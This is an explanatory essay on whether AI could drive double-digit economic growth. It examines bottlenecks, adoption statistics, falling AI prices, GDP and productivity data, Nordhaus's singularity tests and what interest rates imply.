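The gap between narrow and broad capability may not last. A company with thousands of automated researchers could assign many of them to the work AI does badly, for example by designing better ways to judge a treatment plan or train a robot. They would still need data from hospitals and building sites, and that data accumulates slowly. A long delay is therefore more plausible than a permanent gap, though its length is hard to predict.

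### Power, chips, money and politics

AI progress could also slow because developers run out of money, chips or electricity. AI research has relied on rapidly growing computing power, and that growth cannot outpace the rest of the economy indefinitely. If AI investment started at 2% of a country's output and doubled every year while output grew by 2% a year, it would reach about 30% of output after four years, well above the 20% that Jones and Tonetti use for all investment. Spending growth would have to slow unless AI had already made the country much richer.

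Goldin puts the cost of the current AI build-out at $2.4 trillion and says growing debt and inflated share prices are funding it. Goldin is certain the bubble will burst and cause a market crash, but gives no date. A crash would harm growth because investors would stop paying for new computers at the same time as falling retirement savings made people spend less. Some of today's growth also comes from building data centers, and would end when construction ended.

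Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so more investment can't immediately increase the supply of electricity or chips. Goldin warns that data centers could push up energy prices, which would keep inflation and interest rates higher for everyone. People living near data centers also object to their noise, their water use and how few permanent jobs they bring, and this opposition can delay or cancel projects. Companies can often build elsewhere, so cancellations would slow AI as a whole only if many places refused at once or the alternative sites lacked power.

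Regulation can preserve a weak link after AI has made it unnecessary. If a law requires a doctor to approve every prescription, the number of doctors limits the number of prescriptions, even if AI never makes a mistake. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish research that AI could do from research that AI actually does, and expect that political limits could slow deployment substantially.

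Charles Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the harm sooner, because damaging one link can halt production. A criminal who used AI to shut down the payment system would stop nearly every business from working, whereas an AI that made payments perfect would hardly raise output.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that growth above 10% would require five conditions to hold together:

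- AI automates work quickly throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI produces.
- Firms invest in the extra output and find buyers for it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but they have doubts about how much it will speed up economic growth. They call growth of 4 to 5% a year a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than growth above 10%. That would still be remarkable, since growth of 4.7% doubles income in 15 years. They have also bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They could win that bet even if growth were far faster than in any year since the Second World War.

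### How fast automation would have to be

A bottleneck holds back growth only as long as people have to do the work. In Jones and Tonetti's model, once capital's share of income has settled, output per person grows at roughly

0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate

where the automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year.

| Automation rate | Growth per person |
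|---|---|
| 1.7% (US businesses, starting rate in the slow case) | 2.9% |
| 4% (computer industry, starting rate in the fast case) | 6.2% |
| 10% | 14.8% |
| 20% | 29.1% |

Actual growth has been below the 2.9% in the first row, partly because the formula leaves out a small drag on productivity that Jones and Tonetti assume will fade.

Growth can therefore be rapid despite strong bottlenecks, but only if automation stays very fast for a long time. If machines took over 20% of the remaining human tasks each year, they would be doing almost 90% of today's human tasks within a decade.

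Korinek and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They treat tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and vary how quickly AI improves and spreads. In their modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, and in the middle scenario it is 8.3% higher. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32% higher, and growth reaches 15% a year. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. Charles Jones is one of the paper's five economists, so the same researcher's models can produce either very slow or very fast growth, depending on the pace of automation.

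Much of the disagreement is about that pace. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones assumes. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise attributes the divide largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Jones's best counterexample is the self-driving car, which shows that the last few situations a machine has to master can take much longer than all the others. Autonomous cars completed a US government race in the desert in 2005, but more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving.

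Some human work may also remain without slowing the economy. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) separates bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. In the model, all bottleneck work becomes automated as computing power expands, and output then grows with computing power even if people keep some supplementary jobs. Live music is a plausible example of supplementary work, because factories can expand without more concerts.

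On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas said such jobs could still matter for growth because people value some services partly for being provided by a person, and the number of people is limited. If richer customers spent most of their income on these services, measured growth would slow even if factories needed no workers. Restrepo's result therefore depends on people continuing to want much more of what machines can make.

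## How fast is AI spreading, and who adopts it first?

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030 differ widely, partly because some assume much faster adoption than others. More than a billion people already use AI, but that alone doesn't point to the extreme scenario, because AI can reach that many people long before it does much of their work. About four in five American firms still report not using it.

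### Why adoption slows down

New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so a graph of their users over time looks like an S. Growth speeds up because people often adopt a technology after seeing others use it, and it slows when few people are left to join. The table compares exponential growth, in which the share of people using a technology doubles every year, with a simple S-shaped curve, in which the ratio of users to non-users doubles every year.

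| Year | Share doubles every year | S-shaped curve | Growth of the S-shaped curve over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 98% |
| 3 | 8% | 7.5% | 93% |
| 5 | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| 7 | 128% (impossible) | 56% | 44% |
| 9 | | 84% | 16% |

For the first three years the two paths are almost identical, so early data can't show where adoption will level off. On the S-shaped curve the growth rate falls from the beginning, but the number of new users keeps rising until about half of all people have adopted AI.

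ChatGPT fits this pattern. According to Tech.eu, its weekly users grew from 100 million in 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025, so they nearly tripled each year. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all, about 50% more than a year earlier. The company still gained around 400 million users that year, compared with about 350 million the year before. If the earlier growth rate had continued, ChatGPT's weekly users would have outnumbered the world's population by early 2028.

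The amount of AI each person uses can grow much further than the number of users. Someone who asked a chatbot one question a week in 2024 may now have several agents working all day. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026. User growth can explain only a small part of that, so the average customer must be paying a lot more.

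The apparent acceleration in AI revenue growth may come from adding two companies together. Todd estimates that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If OpenAI starts with 90% of their combined revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year while Anthropic grows tenfold, the total grows about 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. Todd therefore thinks the test is whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

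Spending can't keep growing at these rates for long either. In a later essay, Todd put the two companies' combined annualized revenue at $100 billion by July 2026. If that grew eightfold every year, it would exceed world output in about three and a half years.

The supply of chips is a more immediate limit on how fast AI can spread. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their basic computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Demand may have grown even faster for a time. Todd notes that the price of renting AI chips, which usually falls by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months in early 2026.

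### Who counts as a user?

Estimates of AI adoption range from less than a tenth to more than two-fifths, depending on whom researchers ask and what they ask about.

| Measure | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 15 to 64 worldwide who used generative AI | 18.8% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| People aged 15 to 64 in the US who used generative AI | 33.0% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| People in the US who say they use generative AI for work | About 41% | November 2025 |
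| US firms that use AI in any business function | 17–20% | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| The same, counting each firm by its number of employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| US firms that use AI to produce goods or services | About 9% | June 2025 |

The worldwide figure comes from Microsoft's quarterly estimates, which Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) summarizes. The US figure for the same quarter comes from Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*. Microsoft uses anonymous data from its own products and adjusts them for differences in devices, internet access and population. A person counts as a user after a single visit to any of 19 AI tools, according to Forsal's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*.

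Even so, Microsoft's estimate may be too low. About 5.3 billion people are between 15 and 64, so 18.8% of them is about 1 billion, fewer than OpenAI alone reported three months later. OpenAI's total includes people of other ages and may count some people more than once. But Microsoft also has less data on countries where few people use its products. It puts China's share at 16.4%, while Forsal reports that official Chinese statistics are much higher.

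The share of firms using AI is lower than the share of workers using it mainly because most firms are tiny and the figure counts every firm equally. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights firms by number of employees, the share rises from 18% to 32%. That is closer to the 41% of people who say they use generative AI for work (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Part of the remaining gap probably comes from employees who use AI even though their firm hasn't adopted it.

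A change in a survey question makes AI adoption by firms look much faster than it was. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the Census Bureau asked until November 2025 whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and has since asked whether it used AI in any business function. The rise from about 9% in June 2025 to 18% at the end of the year therefore doesn't mean that adoption doubled in six months. On the old question, the share rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Allen finds that it grew by 68% in the year to September 2025.

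Growth looks slower on the new question. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December to May. Even a steady rise from 17% to 20% over that period would amount to growth of only about 50% a year. Between 20% and 23% of firms expected to use AI within six months. Such plans are worth taking seriously, because the Federal Reserve found that firms' plans at the start of 2025 matched their actual use by June.

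None of these measures shows how much work AI does. If 41% of workers use AI for one hour in a 40-hour week, they use it in about 1% of all working hours. If they use it for a full eight-hour day each week, the figure is 8%. Surveys that only ask people whether they use AI would give the same result in both cases, although the second matters far more for economic growth.

### Faster than electricity, with less to install

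Generative AI has spread faster than earlier technologies. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* by Appel, McCrory and colleagues, cited in Dataconomy (2025), compares adoption times. Personal computers took 20 years to reach most American homes, and electricity took more than 30 years to reach farm households. Generative AI took two years to reach a level of adoption that the internet reached in about five.

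Comparing AI's spread with that of earlier technologies favors AI, because people could try a chatbot in a minute on phones and computers they already owned, while connecting a farm to the power grid required poles and wires. The comparison also covers households more than firms. Acemoglu's low forecast assumes that firms will automate work with AI about as slowly as they adopted electricity and computers. How quickly people try chatbots is weak evidence against that assumption, because a hospital or factory still has to connect AI to its records, train its staff and decide who checks the results.

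Training already seems to lag behind AI use. *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption* (Goron) reports that 63% of Irish workers used AI tools at work, but only 40% of those surveyed said they had received enough training or guidance.

### What falling prices change

The lowest price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks falls about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which summarizes research by Epoch AI on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could correctly answer 75% of the questions on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price of computing fell about one-sixth as fast as the price of AI, and the price of electricity fell about one-fiftieth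 as fast in the century up to 1973.

The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a somewhat lower estimate of about five- to tenfold a year. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr adds that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors are paying for part of the decline.

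Further price cuts do little to spread AI use on tasks where AI is already cheap. Todd's example is an hour of coding that costs $30 if a person does it and 30 cents if AI does. If someone paid $30 an hour spends ten minutes checking the result, the whole job costs $5.30. A 13-fold fall in the price of AI brings that down to $5.02. Halving the checking time would save nine times as much.

The same fall in AI prices matters far more where wages are low. If the person earns $1 an hour, the job costs 47 cents with AI, and most of that is the price of the AI. After the AI's price falls 13-fold, the job costs 19 cents, 60% less. Falling prices also make long projects affordable. Paying $400 to run a team of agents overnight isn't worthwhile for $200 worth of work, but a year later the same run could cost about $31.

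Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* raises the possibility that buyers will put off adopting AI because a better and cheaper product is always a few months away. Waiting makes sense for a company about to spend millions building its systems around one model, but little sense for someone who pays by the month and can switch at any time. It therefore probably delays uses that need a large upfront investment more than it delays simple ones.

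### Are the gaps closing?

Microsoft divides the world into a richer Global North, which includes Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and a poorer Global South. The first three columns come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the last comes from Infobae.

| Share of people aged 15 to 64 using generative AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
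|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North's share divided by South's | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI adoption between the North and the South is widening in percentage points, and Microsoft stresses that adoption is growing more than twice as fast in the North by this measure. In relative terms, the gap has hardly changed. In the second quarter, the share of users grew slightly faster in the South, by 5.2% compared with 4.7% in the North. Two groups on the same S-shaped curve, one a few years behind the other, would also move apart in percentage points at first and converge later. It is too early to tell from the figures whether the South is only late or will level off at a lower share. At its second-quarter pace, the South would need almost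 four years to reach the North's current share.

Lack of internet access accounts for about two-fifths of the gap in AI use between the North and the South. About 90% of people in the North have internet access, compared with 66% in the South. Among people who are online, roughly 31% in the North and 23% in the South used AI in the first quarter. The part of the gap due to internet access will close only as fast as countries build networks and people can afford to connect. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people still lack the basics for using AI, and finds that the gap widens sharply in countries with a GDP per person below $20,000.

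Undercounting AI users in China would also make the gap look too large, if Microsoft counts China as part of the South. China would then have a little under a quarter of the South's working-age people. If 30% of them used AI instead of 16.4%, the South's average would rise by about three percentage points.

Language barriers to using AI have fallen quickly. Models' accuracy on Japanese professional exams rose from about 51% to over 90% in a few generations, and adoption in Japan grew more than three times as fast as in the world as a whole in early 2026. In South Korea, use surged after OpenAI released a model that was much better at Korean. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the number of users also grew by about a third or more in Thailand and by 31% in Laos. Microsoft can't prove that language caused these gains, because several governments were promoting AI at the same time.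 Still, better models removed an obstacle to adoption with little effort from those countries.

The gap in AI use between large and small American firms is not closing. Your AI Reference (2026) reports, using Census data, that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with fewer than 20% of those with four or fewer. Adoption among firms with fewer than 20 employees barely changed between December and May. The survey's yes-or-no question exaggerates the lead of large firms, because a company with many departments can say yes if only one of them uses AI. But it doesn't explain why adoption stalled among small firms, even though they have the least to install. Many may have no work that today's AI does well. Adoption is almost 40% in the information sector and 34% in finance, which produce far more text and code than restaurants and repair shops do.

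The gap between heavy and light users is also widening. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reports that people who have used its Claude models for longer attempt more valuable tasks and are more likely to get a successful answer. PPC Land puts their advantage at about 10% and says it is growing. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of users use nearly ten times as much AI as the median.

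### Do early adopters stay ahead?

Even if AI spreads quickly, it could concentrate income if the first firms and countries to adopt it take customers and profits that latecomers never win back. People who expect this usually argue that early adopters would stay ahead through experience, data and reinvested profits.

Anthropic's finding about experienced users is the most direct evidence for the value of experience, but it doesn't show how much of their success comes from practice. People who didn't find Claude useful may have stopped using it, and early users are more likely to be programmers and others who were already good at this kind of work. To measure the effect of practice, a company could give AI to randomly chosen employees at different times and check whether those who start later do as well after the same number of months. Even if practice explains the whole 10%, a newcomer could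 gain more than that by starting with a better model.

Data should give a more durable advantage. A firm that has used AI for years has records of which answers its customers accepted and which its staff corrected, and rivals can't buy those records. But the advantage lasts only while general models do the task badly without such records. Japanese users, for example, did not need a large Japanese dataset of their own once the leading models could handle the language.

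Reinvesting the savings from AI gives an early adopter only a small lasting lead. If one of two identical shops with sales of $1 million a year adopts AI three years before the other and saves $20,000 a year, it has an extra $60,000 by the time its rival adopts. Invested at 8%, that earns $4,800 a year, which is less than half a percent of sales. The lead becomes much larger if the early shop uses those three years to cut prices and drive its rival out of business, so the outcome depends more on the market than on AI.

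Reinvestment matters much more for companies that build AI, since it pays for their next models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Yet a lead in this industry can still disappear. OpenAI had a long head start with ChatGPT and far more revenue, but Anthropic caught up in about two years by growing faster. Anthropic could also raise billions of dollars, so its success doesn't show that a rival with much less funding could do the same.

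The argument that late adopters can catch up depends on cheap and open models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models a person could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models, so latecomers can get last year's best AI for the price of the hardware. Open models also let organizations adapt AI to a local language, which Microsoft thinks could lower barriers to access. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than people think, because the companies' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. Buyers in countries like Kenya and Bolivia gain from lower prices on either kind of model.

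Whether a one-year delay matters depends on the work. A firm that uses AI to process invoices only needs a model that is good enough, and once it has one, a rival gains almost nothing from using a better one. In stock trading, drug discovery or computer security, success depends on being better than competitors, so a firm with last year's model may lose to one with this year's. Cheap models therefore help latecomers greatly with work like invoice processing but hardly at all in these competitive fields.

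If AI progress sped up, the same delay in adoption would leave latecomers further behind. The leading models now gain about 14 points a year on Epoch's capability index, so someone a year behind is 14 points behind. If progress doubled in speed and latecomers stayed a year behind, they would be 28 points behind, even though they too were improving twice as fast. They could keep the gap from growing only by shortening the delay, which is hardest for small firms and poor countries with slow internet connections.

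## Do growth statistics, market prices and past forecasts fit the claim?

Most people and firms still use AI lightly, so it could be on its way to transforming the economy without having changed the growth figures much. Those figures can show whether growth has already sped up, but they are a poor guide to whether it will. Interest rates and share prices reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong.

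### How much growth comes from building data centers

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest pace in three years, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). This is how much output would rise if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. Over the four quarters to September, growth averaged only about 2.4%, no faster than the roughly 2.5% a year over the previous three years reported in the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026).

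Early growth estimates also change a lot. The table compares the first estimates in *GDP Price Index* (2026), a list of releases from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, with later ones.

| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% |

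The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that the latest revision to business investment came largely from software, mainly because another agency had changed its software price figures. GDP growth measures quantities, so statisticians divide spending by prices. If spending on software rises by 10%, the quantity rises by 10% when the price stays the same and by about 16% when the price falls by 5%. AI prices fall very fast, so small errors in a price index can greatly overstate or understate growth.

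Investment in AI has clearly helped growth. Spending on information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). But the United States imports much of that equipment, and GDP counts only domestic production. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), by the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen, subtracts the imports. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports the results. In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related spending added 0.75 percentage points to growth and imports took away 0.61, leaving a net contribution of 0.14. In the next quarter the net contribution was 0.73 points, about a third of growth as BEA then measured it.

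James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, also arrives at about a third for 2026, but the estimate depends heavily on definitions. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026), technology investment accounts for about 50% of growth in the year to the second quarter if it includes all information processing equipment and imports are ignored. With a narrower definition and imports subtracted, the share is 36%. Both figures include some ordinary office computers and software.

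Even the lower figure doesn't mean that growth would have been a third slower without AI. Other business investment fell year on year for six quarters in a row, and Knightley thinks technology spending may have displaced it. But AI has also raised share prices, which leads shareholders to spend more. Knightley estimates that this extra spending equals 0.44% of GDP. That is probably too high, because it counts the whole $33 trillion rise in households' financial assets since ChatGPT appeared as an effect of AI.

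A building boom raises growth only while spending keeps rising. If spending on American-made data center equipment goes from 1% to 2% of output and stays there, it adds about one percentage point to growth while it rises and nothing afterwards. For AI to raise growth for longer, the people and firms that use the data centers have to become more productive.

### Is AI making workers more productive?

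US labor productivity, or output per hour of work, was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The faster growth began about three years before ChatGPT was released.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), another group of Federal Reserve economists, conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far. They think the recent pickup probably comes from causes that predate the spread of generative AI. The Economist, in The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, suggests that one such cause is tighter immigration policy, which has removed many workers from farming and construction.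 Output per hour is relatively low in those industries, so losing those workers raises the national average even if nobody becomes more productive.

More equipment can also raise labor productivity without any improvement in technology. Economists split its growth into two parts:

growth in output per hour = growth in total factor productivity + capital share × growth in capital per hour

With a capital share of one-third, 3% more equipment per hour of work adds 1% to output per hour. The San Francisco Fed finds that labor productivity has pulled ahead of total factor productivity since the AI investment boom began. It uses a statistical model to detect lasting shifts between slow and fast productivity growth. With data to the end of 2025, the estimated chance that the United States is in a fast period is 57% based on labor productivity, but only 21% based on total factor productivity.

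The same split appeared around 1996, early in the computer and internet boom. When the San Francisco Fed reran its model with data only up to 1997, the signals were about as mixed as they are now. So weak figures today don't rule out a similar boom. But productivity growth fell back in the 2000s, so a repeat of the 1990s would be good for incomes without supporting a forecast of ever faster growth.

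Weak total factor productivity also counts against some versions of the claim more than others. Growth from machines that build more machines would appear mostly in the second part of the formula, but a forecast that AI will speed up research throughout the economy requires total factor productivity to rise.

Soto and colleagues look for AI's effect by comparing industries. Productivity has grown faster in information, finance and professional services, where AI can do more of the work, than in construction or hospitality. A widening gap would be better evidence, but they don't yet see one, because the three groups of industries they compare have kept to roughly the same trends over time. They add that gains from similar earlier technologies arrived years after the investment.

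Executives see little effect either. Central banks and universities asked more than 5,000 of them identical questions in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found no change in productivity or employment at nine firms in ten. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that about 70% of firms in these countries had adopted AI, so the lack of effect is not just an American result or due to firms not having tried AI.

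However, *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, reports that the executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, although more than two-thirds used it regularly. If AI doubled how much they got done in that time, it would raise their total output by about 4%, which a firm could easily fail to notice. The researchers also began asking in November 2025, before most of the growth in AI agents.

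The executives expect productivity to rise by 1.4% over the next three years, with output rising by 0.8% and employment falling by 0.7%, so nearly half of the gain would come from employing fewer people. Employees instead expect employment to rise by 0.5%. Even if the executives are right, productivity growth would be only about half a percentage point a year higher.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP values most things at the price people pay, so a letter from a lawyer who charges $200 adds $200 to GDP. If a free chatbot writes an equally good letter instead, GDP is $200 lower until the person spends the money on something else, although only the lawyer is worse off. Soto and colleagues point out a related problem in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue. If a firm uses AI to do the same work and cuts its price, measured output can fall unless the price index reflects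 the lower price.

Most personal use of AI is free. Knightley cites bank data showing that only about 2 to 3% of American households pay for AI tools, usually $20 to $30 a month. That comes to roughly $1 billion a year in an economy of about $33 trillion. If the 70 million or so working-age Americans who use generative AI each got $20 of value from it a month, the total would be about $17 billion a year, or 0.05% of GDP.

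The gap between what people pay and what they gain could be much larger than that, but it would have to be enormous to hide explosive growth. To hide one percentage point of growth, those 70 million people would each need to gain more than $4,500 of uncounted value in one year, and as much again the next year. AI used at work is harder to miss. The economist William Nordhaus notes that if statisticians underestimate the quality of a firm's software, the gain still appears in what the firm sells. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he therefore looked for unexplained productivity gains outside the information technology industries, and found no general acceleration.

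### Nordhaus's tests

That was one of six tests. Nordhaus defines a "singularity" as growth that keeps accelerating, and in practice as a growth rate above 20% a year. In the underlying model, growth is self-reinforcing if firms can easily replace labor with information capital, such as computers and software.

In Nordhaus's simulation, information capital improves by 10% a year and its elasticity of substitution with labor is 1.25. Growth looks nearly normal for decades, then accelerates sharply after about 70 years. Annual growth passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. His six tests check for the same signs in US data, mostly up to 2014. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows three of them with newer figures, updated in July 2026.

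| Test | Nordhaus's result | Newer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labor are easy substitutes | Ambiguous, since the elasticity is close to one | No reliable up-to-date measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | Failed | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Passed, with a singularity around 2100 | Still rising, and labor's share is the lowest since 1947 |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | Failed | Stanford dropped the test |
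| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Passed, with a singularity more than 100 years away | Still rising |
| Productivity gains are hiding outside official statistics | Failed | No regular measure |

The dates come from extending past trends. Capital's share was rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, and at that rate it would reach 80% around 2100. Nordhaus calls this a primitive exercise, and it is especially weak here because change in the model is slow for decades and then very fast. Nordhaus's 2021 article used seven tests. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Are we approaching the singularity*, two put the singularity more than 100 years away and five failed.

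The Stanford lab dropped the capital-output test because the ratio could move either way. Companies may build a lot of AI before it does much work, which would raise the ratio, but once machines can run production by themselves, each one should produce more, which would lower the ratio. The lab also added its own indicators, such as electricity generation. Of its 12 indicators, six are neutral, four give mild evidence for a transformation and two give strong evidence. The lab sees no decisive evidence overall.

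Stanford compares each indicator with what one would expect if its trend had stopped in 2010, so an indicator that had been rising for decades can be rated "strong" just by continuing to rise. This applies to both of the strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. They fit a slow shift toward capital that began long before generative AI, and neither shows a break that AI might have caused.

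One of the neutral indicators comes closer to measuring whether machines are building machines. Stanford estimates how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to owners of capital, and how much to workers, across the whole supply chain. If capital's share reached 100%, machines would be reproducing themselves without human labor. That share has been flat or slightly falling.

### Explosive curves through history

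In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson modeled about two million years of world output as a series of exponential growth periods, each far faster than the last. The economy doubled roughly every 230,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industrialization. Hanson reasoned that after another jump of similar size, output could double in between a week and a month.

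David Roodman's 2020 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used one continuous curve instead. Roodman assumed that the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, added random shocks, and estimated from the data whether a larger economy grows faster or slower. Over the past 12,000 years it grew faster, and by enough that the fitted curve reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047. Roodman took this as a reason to think that steady growth is less natural than it looks, not as a literal forecast.

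The early data are very weak because nobody recorded world output in 5000 BC. Researchers multiply rough guesses about population by an income close to subsistence, so most of the long curve reflects population. The curve also contains few independent events. The start of farming and the Industrial Revolution account for most of the acceleration, and when data points are centuries apart, a smooth curve and two sudden jumps can fit them about equally well. Two jumps are little evidence of when a third will come or how large it will be.

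The most serious objection is that growth has not kept accelerating since about 1960. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, the time world output took to double fell from more than 200 years between 1500 and 1820 to an average of 44 years between 1820 and 1950, and about 15 years between 1950 and 1973. A self-accelerating economy should then have doubled even faster, but from 1973 to 2003 doubling took about 22 years. In Roodman's model, this slowdown can only be a run of bad luck.

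Growth used to accelerate because more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The end of that loop better explains why growth stopped accelerating. The long record therefore supports the claim that growth accelerates while output can be turned into more minds, and AI might make that possible again. The record provides very little evidence about whether AI will do so by 2047, because it contains no information about AI.

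### What interest rates imply

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that long-term real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected explosive growth. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save today, and many would rather borrow and spend now, so rates would have to be high to persuade them to save. A widespread belief that AI will kill everyone would also raise rates, since people would see no point in saving for later. Low rates would then be evidence that investors expect neither outcome.

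The standard formula is

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth of consumption

where γ measures how much people dislike having their spending vary over time. If γ is one and people normally expect consumption to grow by 2% a year, the effect on a ten-year bond depends on what they believe and when they think it will happen.

| What investors believe | Rise in the ten-year real rate |
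|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year for the whole decade | 8 points |
| Normal growth for seven years, then 15% a year for three | 3.9 points |
| A one in five chance of 10% growth for the whole decade | 1.2 points |
| Explosive growth that starts in year 11 | None |

Real rates on ten-year US government bonds were mostly close to 2% in 2024 and 2025, after being below zero in 2021. Stanford's July 2026 update still counts them as only mild evidence, which means they were higher than in between 80% and 95% of the outcomes its model considers normal. Such rates are hard to reconcile with a general belief that 10% growth will start soon, but they easily fit a belief that it has a small chance of happening or will start later.

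Rising interest rates also have ordinary explanations. According to Khaleej Times, strong demand was pushing up US inflation in late 2026, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December and again in early 2027. Governments are also borrowing heavily. AI may be raising rates because companies need so much money for data centers, and that would happen even if the investments eventually earned poor returns.

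The test also assumes that the people who save will share in the growth. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs and make a few people very rich have a reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down. Rich investors' expectations probably matter more, because they own most of the assets, but moderate rates are still weaker evidence against fast, unequal growth than against fast growth that everyone shares.

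Share prices are weaker evidence. Knightley notes that the Nasdaq index has risen by 130% since ChatGPT appeared. Investors would pay more for technology companies whether they expected the whole economy to boom or expected those companies to take profits from everyone else.

### Forecasts of AI and forecasts of growth

Investors may be slow to notice what AI can do, as forecasters were. In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and the public missed by the most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies passed that by July. AI experts did better but were too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd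 himself forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

Forecasts of economic growth have not failed in the same way. In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund forecast 2026 growth of 2.1% in the United States and 1.1% in the euro area. US growth has since run a few tenths of a point above the forecast. Forecasts for single quarters have missed in both directions. Economists expected US growth of 1.8% in the second quarter of 2026. BEA first reported 1.5%, then revised it to 2.2%.

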